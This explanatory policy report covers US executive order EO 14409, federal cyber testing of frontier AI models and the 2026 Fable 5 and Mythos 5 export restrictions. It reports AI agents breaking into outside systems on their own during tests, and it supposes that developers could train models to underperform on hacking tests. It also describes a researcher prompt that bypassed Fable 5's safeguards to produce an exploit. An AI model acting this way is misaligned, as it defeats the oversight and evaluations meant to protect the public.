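The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work under section 3. They must consult the National Cyber Director (acting for the White House chief of staff), the president's science and technology adviser and the Secretary of Commerce. Their main product is the classified benchmark and its threshold.

The Director of the NSA makes the final decision. The Director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War, but can overrule them. The order does not list the Treasury or Commerce among those to be consulted, even though the Treasury helps lead the design of the benchmark and Commerce's center, CAISI, already tests models with their developers.

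The order isn't completely clear about what the NSA Director decides. In the Federal Register version, the words "such a determination" follow a passage about setting the threshold. On a literal reading, the Director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't name the official who applies it to a particular model. Developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether their model qualifies. The usual interpretation, shared by the law firm Ropes & Gray, is that the Director also makes the final decision on whether a model is designated. The difference probably matters little in practice, because an agency that controls both a secret test and its threshold will have great influence over every result.

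The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls the benchmark a process "against which industry may assess their models", which sounds like a test that companies could run themselves. That doesn't quite match the order, under which agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public won't get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. Keeping the questions secret could prevent developers from training their models to pass or fail them, but secret criteria make it difficult to plan a release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to assess their models' cyber capabilities internally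 and to consider getting security clearances for staff.

Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies while they are still developing it, and can help choose the trusted partners that receive it early.

On August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration presented it to companies the next day. The framework may not have been entirely finished, however. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

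Trump had told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but reports differ on how much the agencies involved them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the meeting. Both reports could be true if the earlier draft was incomplete. The framework isn't classified, but the White House had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

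Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for the development, publication, release and distribution of new models. The May draft had the same wording, so opponents of the draft did not win this protection by delaying it. Levi and colleagues see the voluntary framework as a continuation of the Biden White House's approach in 2023, when it secured promises from leading developers to test their systems before release. Trump's version focuses more narrowly on cybersecurity and national security, and makes the government's own test central.

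### Which models are covered?

The order sets out a procedure for defining "covered frontier model" but does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. The word "frontier" adds no requirement to the procedure, so a small, cheap model that was unusually good at breaking into networks could qualify even if it was mediocre at everything else.

According to sources cited in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), the August framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. If the sources are right, the framework departs from the order in three ways.

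Open-weight models are currently left out, although nothing in the order excludes them and the NSA could in principle find that one exceeds the threshold. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies that they were considering whether to include open models later.

"State-of-the-art" is also a moving standard, and Axios reported that the framework doesn't define it clearly. Suppose the best current model scores 60 on the NSA's benchmark and the threshold is 50. A year later, ten developers might have models above 50. A fixed threshold would cover all ten models, but a rule based on the state of the art might cover only the best two or three. Which is better depends on whether defenders have used that year to patch everything a 50-point model can find. If they have, such a model is much less dangerous than it was. Otherwise, it's as dangerous as before and many more people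 have one.

"National security risks" is a broader phrase than "advanced cyber capabilities" and could include help with biological weapons. But the sources may have used the phrase loosely, so it is weak evidence of what the order covers.

The order refers to "AI developers" without limiting the term to American companies. But a foreign company may not want to hand an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency, and Ropes & Gray expects that doing so could raise concerns about national security and data sovereignty in its home country.

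### Compute and capability thresholds compared

The reporting duty in President Biden's EO 14110 depended mainly on the number of operations used to train a model. Coverage under EO 14409 depends instead on what the finished model can do, so the two criteria wrongly include or exclude different models.

**Capable models trained with little compute.** Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, that takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 12% of Biden's general threshold. The developer then uses another 10% of that compute to train the model to break into simulated networks, and it becomes very good at hacking. The total is only about 13% of the threshold, so Biden's rule would not have covered the model. The NSA's benchmark would identify it, but only if someone submitted it, and a small developer might not realize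 that its model was worth submitting.

A video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have exceeded Biden's threshold, although it might be useless for hacking. Under a capability test, its developer avoids a review. This advantage is smaller for general-purpose chatbots, because those trained with the most compute tend to be good at programming, which is much of the skill needed to find flaws in software.

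A developer can often make a finished model much better with a small amount of extra training. If the original run used 9 × 10^25 operations and the update adds 3%, the total remains below 10^26, so a threshold set at that level would not cover the improved model. A capability test can also miss the improvement, because it describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. The NSA would have to test again after each important update. Trump told the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark, but the order doesn't specify when an updated model counts as a new one.

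**Tools around a model.** A model can do more with a command line, a debugger and a program that runs many attempts in parallel. Suppose it has a 5% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If the threshold were a 50% success rate, this model would be far below it with one attempt and well above it with 20. A capability test can measure this difference, unlike a count of training operations, but its result depends on the computing time and tools the testers provide. Testers should probably provide plenty of both, because attackers can add better tools after the release.

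Developers can also evade either kind of threshold. They could misstate their computing records, or train a model to do badly on hacking tasks and restore the ability later. They have little need to do so under a voluntary framework, since they can avoid a designation by not participating.

The government could use both thresholds together, with compute as the early sign of which models to test. EO 14409 contains only the test.

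### The costs of a wrong designation

Any threshold will put some models on the wrong side. Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year, and 4 of them would give attackers a serious advantage. The NSA might get these results:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Designated as covered** | 3 | 2 |
| **Not designated** | 1 | 14 |

Two harmless models go through review, and their developers might delay each by up to 30 days. Government testers also lose time on them, and hospitals or banks that wanted to use them for defense have to wait. The dangerous model that the NSA missed goes on sale, and defenders get no head start.

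Now suppose the NSA lowers its threshold and catches all four dangerous models, but false alarms rise from two to five. The three extra false alarms could cause another 90 days of delay. If each day costs a developer $2 million in lost sales, catching the fourth model costs $180 million. This would be worth paying if the early review prevented more than $180 million of damage. The total damage that attackers could do with the model is too high a figure to use here, because defenders would not prevent all of it even with a month's warning.

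These figures are invented, but a successful attack on a power grid or a payment system could plausibly cost far more than $180 million, which is a reason to set a fairly low threshold. However, false alarms burden developers, while most of the harm from misses falls on the public. Developers who expect too many false alarms can leave a voluntary system. If the developers of two dangerous models left, the NSA would catch only the other two, one fewer than with the higher threshold. The Congressional Research Service warned that gaps could arise because major developers might decline to take part or because the criteria might be too narrow.

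### What the definition leaves out

The order's benchmark does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear risks. A model could give a novice expert help with a pathogen and still not be designated a covered frontier model if it were poor at hacking. CAISI can test for that ability under its own agreements with developers, but under the text of the order, the result does not affect designation.

The definition partly covers loss of control. An AI agent that escapes from its test environment or breaks into other computers needs hacking skills, which the benchmark measures. But the benchmark isn't designed to show whether an agent would do this without being told to, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how likely they are to do so. According to 高, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed shortly before the August meeting that their agents had broken into outside systems on their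 own during tests.

Designation also does not depend on how well the developer protects the model's weights, and the order sets no security requirements for the developer's data centers. If a thief copied the weights during the 30-day review, attackers could start using the model before the trusted partners received it.

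## Which agencies carry out the evaluations?

The NSA, CAISI and the Department of Energy do most of the publicly known federal testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. CISA, the Treasury and ONCD help write the rules and get the benefits to network defenders, but are not publicly known to test frontier models themselves.

| Agency | What it tests | Basis for the work | Resources | Reports to |
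|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSA** | Cyber capability, in classified tests | EO 14409 | Secret budget, secure facilities, staff with clearances | Secretary of War; the Director of National Intelligence oversees its intelligence work |
| **CAISI** | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, in unclassified tests; foreign models | Commerce Department instructions, the AI Action Plan, agreements with developers | $10 million a year | NIST and the Secretary of Commerce; reportedly also the White House |
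| **Energy** | Nuclear and radiological risks | Its own nuclear duties; until June 2026, also Biden's memorandum | National laboratories, supercomputers, weapons designers | Secretary of Energy |
| **CISA** | No known tests of its own | EO 14409 | Ties to infrastructure operators | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| **Treasury** | No known tests of its own | EO 14409 | Ties to banks; runs GOLD EAGLE | The president |
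| **ONCD** | No known tests of its own | EO 14409 | A policy staff in the White House | The president |

### The NSA

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps defend the government's most sensitive ones, so its staff know which attacks work against real, well-defended targets. Public hacking exercises are a poor substitute for that knowledge. Their experience is the best reason for giving the NSA the classified benchmark and the final decision on the threshold.

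It also creates a conflict of interest. A model that is good at finding unpatched flaws is useful for spying, and the NSA may see it a month before other trusted partners do. The Federal Register text of EO 14409 makes the government's access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". A developer could try to use that clause to stop the NSA from using a model under review in its own operations, but the order doesn't specify what the limits must be. The agency already had some experience with such models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an Axios report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026, when only about 40 organizations had access.

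The order doesn't say which part of the NSA should do the testing. The agency's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, is the most likely candidate because Biden had assigned it the classified cyber tests. In NSPM-11, Trump also gave the center a role in government partnerships with companies to protect their models, and set a deadline of October 3, 2026 for forming them. The White House singled out "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one. Officials had complained in April that Chinese labs were doing this with millions of queries to American models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

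The NSA's budget and staffing are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many people it has assigned to the benchmark. There is little doubt about its hacking expertise, but its ability to get a model to perform at its best is harder to judge, because that takes a different skill, and people with that skill can earn far more at an AI company.

### CAISI's names and duties

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell. When the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the center kept testing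 models and published an evaluation of those made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many people had expected it to shift from safety to promoting AI.

The "super intelligence" name followed in autumn 2026. A House bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the abbreviation CAISI.

Most of the current duties NIST lists for the center concern the testing and foreign assessments described earlier, with a focus on "demonstrable risks". Hacking fits that description because a tester can show a model breaking into a computer today. Dangers that might appear only in later models, such as an AI system that resists human control, fit it less well.

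CAISI's other duties are closer to trade policy. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help NIST staff secure US "dominance" of international standards. An office with those goals could be reluctant to publicize serious problems in American models, because foreign regulators would quote the results. There is no public evidence that these goals have changed a finding.

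CAISI's main asset is its access to developers. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and testing before and after release. Axios reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions. The small office therefore had working relationships with five of the most important American developers a month before Trump signed EO 14409.

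### CAISI's directors

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its work. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. It then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Mitchell's sources said the department changed its mind while Burns was still being hired. Axios wrote that he was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job.

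A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Burns's previous job is therefore an obvious possible explanation, but the department did not confirm it.

Fall led CAISI for about three months. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his resignation was confirmed on July 20, which was 12 days before the deadline for the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The center still had no permanent director when the story appeared on November 8.

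### CAISI's money and people

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts NIST's total funding for the year at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI. CAISI therefore gets up to about 18% of NIST's AI money and about half of one percent of its total budget. CAISI's British counterpart has about eight times as much funding as CAISI, according to ABC News.

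Recent figures for CAISI's staff are much harder to find, but the budget puts a rough limit on their number. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, $10 million pays for 33 and leaves almost nothing for computing. CAISI can borrow staff from other agencies, and developers may let it run their models for free. But elicitation can take a lot of computing time, and a tester who runs out will underestimate the model's capabilities.

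The House science committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026 to advance a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. With $100 million, CAISI could employ 150 specialists at the cost assumed above and have $55 million left for computing and other expenses. Congress would still have to appropriate any money the bill authorizes.

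Pay may be a bigger obstacle than the total budget. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told Obernolte at a July hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted an organization able to attract them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap.

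A law would give CAISI some protection, because a future Commerce secretary could not simply abolish the center. But it might not stay inside NIST. The House Science Committee's draft text (2026) provides for a possible study of moving it elsewhere in Commerce or making it a separate agency.

### CISA, the Treasury and ONCD

CISA and the Treasury can help design a review of AI models because both know the organizations that would have to cope with an attack.

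CISA works with the operators of power grids, hospitals, water systems and other infrastructure. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a common type of industrial controller, CISA should have a good idea of who uses it and how to reach them. The Treasury has similar ties to banks and payment companies, and it runs the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. These connections matter most when the government and a developer choose trusted partners, because giving early access to organizations that can't use it does little good.

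CISA's staff losses could limit how much it can do for, say, a rural hospital that has one person looking after all its computers.

ONCD has no known testing laboratory, but the other agencies must consult its head, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, about the framework and the threshold. Under NSPM-11, he and Kratsios also review the government's standard methods for testing national security AI before agencies publish them.

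### The Department of Energy

Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires people who know how to build one. The Energy Department employs them, mainly at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which belong to its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The department also has some of the world's fastest supercomputers and buildings where staff can legally work with weapons secrets. No other civilian agency could easily duplicate this expertise and these facilities.

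When Biden gave the Department of Energy its testing role in 2024, the department presented the work as part of a wider effort. Its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* lists risk testing alongside improving AI systems and strengthening the American AI industry. The department has reasons besides testing to be interested in AI, and its laboratories would probably keep buying and building AI systems if the testing stopped.

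Trump did not publicly renew the duty to test for nuclear and radiological risks when he replaced Biden's memorandum. The Energy Department's jobs under NSPM-11 include helping companies secure their models, planning computing facilities and applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's program for AI in science.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) may well continue testing AI models even if it isn't required to. It is already responsible for slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, and Anthropic says it has worked with NNSA specialists since 2024 to test Claude models for nuclear risks. But an agency that tests voluntarily can stop when its budget gets tight, and the public might not find out.

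### Where the mandates overlap

Both the NSA and CAISI test cyber capability. There is a good case for having two tests, because CAISI can discuss its results freely with developers and the NSA can use tasks based on secret knowledge of real targets. Two teams are also less likely to make the same mistake.

Problems arise when CAISI's and the NSA's results differ. Suppose a model does no better than its predecessor on CAISI's tasks, and its developer plans an ordinary release. The NSA then finds that the model can take over a copy of a control system used in power stations, and designates the model as a covered frontier model. The developer's engineers ask what the model did so that they can train it not to. The NSA may be unable to tell them, and CAISI may not know.

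Biden's memorandum required agencies to send their results to CAISI where secrecy rules allowed. The public texts of EO 14409 and NSPM-11 do not replace that requirement, though the NSA can still choose to share results. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed matters the order left unclear, including what roles organizations should have in technical work such as developing the benchmark.

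It is also unclear which office a developer should contact. CAISI is officially industry's main contact for testing, but EO 14409 doesn't name an office for developers to approach, and the Super Intelligence Force also deals with the companies. Agencies that form partnerships with companies under NSPM-11 have to coordinate their approaches only "when practicable".

OpenAI and Google can afford staff in Washington to keep track of the agencies involved, but a company with 40 employees whose model turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking probably can't. Having several points of contact also makes it easier for a developer to take an unwelcome result to a friendlier office, although there is no public evidence that any company has done so.

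### The contest over control

Trump administration officials have reportedly disagreed about who should control the testing. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, some of whom work for the departments involved, so their explanations deserve more caution than the basic facts.

In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that EO 14409 was a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The sources also said Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

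The order supports part of this account because it gives Commerce only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI. The omission is striking because CAISI had signed three new testing agreements the month before. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI at about the time Trump signed the order, so at least one developer did not want the center's role reduced.

By October the White House was apparently trying to oversee CAISI more closely. The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. Each account makes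 the official's own side look better, though both could be true.

In November, two former officials, who asked to remain anonymous to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. They were apparently different people from The Information's sources, so it is fairly likely that CAISI's staff now answer to the White House in some way, though the reasons are much less certain.

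ABC News reported that critics of the move worry officials could soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. CAISI was never legally independent, because the Commerce secretary works for the president. But NIST's reputation depends on accurate measurement, so its managers had a strong reason to resist pressure to change a result. That protection is weaker if the testers report directly to the officials who negotiate with AI companies. Reporting directly is faster, though, which would matter if a test found something alarming a few days before a release.

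Trump has since placed the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, above these agencies. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are members. Clayton already oversees the NSA's intelligence work, so he is well placed to settle its disputes with CAISI. He may also be more inclined to trust the NSA because he knows it better.

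### Outside contributors

CAISI gets some of its tests from outside the government. Since February 2025, it has had a research agreement with Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models. The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out on October 28, 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions, reviewed by people with doctorate-level training, on subjects such as designing and making molecules. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject.

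Most of the questions in DualChem are ambiguous requests, where the same process could make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they were typically right about half the time, while the best was right roughly 67% of the time. Models often identified a possible harmful use and answered anyway. The researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

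Scale's research lead described DualChem's aim as learning how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Its questions can't measure that directly, because no novices take part. A model might give a correct answer that a beginner can't follow, or a slightly wrong one that still saves weeks of work. DualChem is more useful for comparing models and finding gaps in their refusals.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. It also has commercial interests in this field. Its head of policy said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" for any subject the government cares about. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. These interests are a good reason for CAISI to check the questions and scoring itself, though they don't make DualChem wrong.

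CAISI also has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying data and models without their owners handing them over. With the right software, a developer and the government could run a test together and see only the score, which could help because neither wants to give the other its model or test questions.

Rajeev Gupta of the cyber insurance company Cowbell has proposed a much larger role for outsiders. He doubted that any agency had the expertise and staff to evaluate models as fast as AI is advancing, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). He suggested a body similar to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. AI labs would supply money, talent and equipment, and the government would supply the legal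 authority. This would ease the shortage of staff, but AI developers don't need a federal license to release a model, so they would have less reason to take the body's criticism seriously than nuclear plant owners, who need a license to operate their plants.

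## How does a model go through federal review, and is taking part voluntary?

In a federal review, a developer gives government testers access to a model before release. If the NSA designates the model as a covered frontier model, the developer and the government can choose its first outside users together. No law requires a developer to take part. But in June 2026 the administration used export controls against two newly released Anthropic models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the administration's request.

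EO 14409 sets out the general procedure, and agencies and developers have described some of what they do in practice. The White House is keeping the August framework private, so public information about it comes only from press reports.

| Step | What happens | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | The developer and CAISI agree on terms for testing | NIST and the developers |
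| **Request** | The developer asks whether a model counts as covered | EO 14409; press reports add that open-weight models are exempt |
| **Designation** | The NSA Director decides, using a classified threshold | EO 14409 |
| **Access** | The government gets the model for up to 30 days | EO 14409; press reports mention agreed security terms |
| **Trusted partners** | The developer and the government choose early users | EO 14409; company statements about two releases in June 2026 |
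| **Wider release** | The developer releases the model | Company statements and press reports; EO 14409 has no approval step |

### The agreement

According to MeriTalk, CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May 5, 2026.

By that day CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. A company that signs with CAISI, a small civilian office, may therefore have its models tested by staff from the NSA or the nuclear laboratories.

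The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. In the summer of 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer not taking part. In June, the White House was urging it to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others did, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

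EO 14409 doesn't require a CAISI agreement for review, so a developer without one could apparently go straight to the agencies that run the framework. The difference may be small in practice, since Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way.

### The request and the designation

A developer that asks about a model during development can plan its release earlier, but the answer may become outdated. A model just below the threshold in January could be well above it after two more months of training.

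Neither the order nor press reports about the August framework make clear whether testing begins before a model is designated a "covered frontier model". The order gives the government up to 30 days with covered models, which implies that the designation comes first. But the NSA can't measure a model's hacking ability without running the model or relying on someone else's results. Some testing must therefore happen before the 30 days begin, perhaps on an early version or under a CAISI agreement, unless the agencies treat a likely candidate as covered from the start.

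Those reports show that a developer of open-weight models can choose not to take part for now. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released.

Even participating companies may have trouble following the procedure exactly. Axios reported that officials showed them the final text in early August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they are partly working from memory.

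### What the government gets, and on what terms

EO 14409 makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These would mostly bind the government, which would have to keep the developer's secrets and protect the model from theft. But the order only lists these topics, without the details a developer needs, such as how many officials can use the model, whether they can keep its outputs, and when they have to delete their copy. Ropes & Gray advised companies to scrutinize the terms before opting in. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants will also face probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results.

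The simplest way to give testers access is to connect them to the developer's own servers. This keeps the weights where they are, but the developer could see the testers' questions, some of which are secret. Running the model on a classified government system instead protects the questions but puts a copy of the weights in a second place, where a spy or a dishonest employee could steal it. The NSA's method is not public.

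In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to have technical staff work alongside the testers and to provide significant computing power. The computing power should help CAISI, which has little money for it, but it also makes the testers more dependent on the company whose product they are judging.

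### The 30-day window

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Many press accounts shorten this to 30 days before public release, although the two releases can be weeks apart. AP (2026), for example, described vetting for up to 30 days before the models' "public release".

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on March 31, 2027, and to everyone else on April 21.

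| | Under the order's text | Under the press version |
|---|---|---|
| **Government access can begin** | March 1 | March 22 |
| **Trusted partners get the model** | March 31 | March 31 |
| **Public release** | April 21 | April 21 |
| **Government's head start over the partners** | 30 days | 9 days |
| **Government's head start over the public** | 51 days | 30 days |

In this example, the text gives the government three more weeks with the model. It also makes the process longer for the developer, because the time with trusted partners is added to the 30 days.

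Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer ten. The order also counts back from a planned date, which could change. If the developer in the example found a bug and postponed the partner release to April 14, it's unclear from the order whether the government could keep the model for 44 days or would have to stop at 30.

A more serious gap is that the order sets no minimum time between release to partners and release to the public. A developer could follow every step, give the model to a hospital network on March 31 and release it to the public on April 1, leaving the hospitals one day to fix their systems.

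### Choosing the trusted partners

Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order doesn't set criteria for who qualifies as a partner or limit the number of partners.

Two releases on June 26, 2026, before the framework existed, suggest how this can work. The government let Anthropic restore its Mythos 5 model to some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 the same day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the participants as "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". AP described them as roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved, and OpenAI had not named any of them.

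It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether it only shared a list of customers or needed permission for each one. Anthropic legally needed permission because its models were under export controls at the time.

Early access is valuable for reasons that have little to do with security. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is usually good at writing software, so a bank with a month's head start could use it to get ahead of its competitors as well as to patch its systems. Ropes & Gray warned that partner selection could create tiers of companies with different access. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress described a hypothetical in which officials secretly give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Without published criteria, an outsider would struggle to rule this out.

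Foreign partners' access to models is also uncertain. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release.

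### The wider release

On paper, the last step belongs entirely to the developer. The order contains no approval, and section 3(c) disclaims any licensing requirement.

But testers and developers won't always agree. Suppose that on day 28 the NSA finds that a model can break into a widely used type of firewall, but the developer thinks its safeguards will stop customers from using it that way. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called it "anybody's guess" what would happen if the 30 days ran out during such a disagreement. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it would have to expect legal and financial trouble. The Brennan Center had a recent example in mind.

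### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed EO 14409. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for cyber defense. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

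At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting foreign access to the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

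The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this was a minor problem. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. The company had an interest in this result. But AP reported that Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose.

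The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, by Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials may have reasoned that if researchers could find one bypass within three days, others would find worse ones, and that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking capabilities. That worry would be reasonable, but it would still be a weak case for cutting off every foreign national worldwide because of one narrow bypass.

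### The legal basis

Mayer Brown identified two grounds in the letter. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

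The regulation does not match the letter well, because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office.

A second problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. Commerce could answer that a user who asks a model enough questions can train a copy on the answers, so access amounts to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered this argument but noted that, in a similar case, the rules don't count releasing a finished program to a foreigner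 in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of its source code.

Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Commerce Department a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence. But the department's authority was doubtful, mainly because of how it responded to that risk.

### How the restrictions ended

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners of Mythos 5, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. The exemption did not yet cover Fable 5, although it had stronger safeguards. This difference makes some sense if officials cared most about the number of users, since Mythos was going to a few vetted organizations.

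The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the restriction, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

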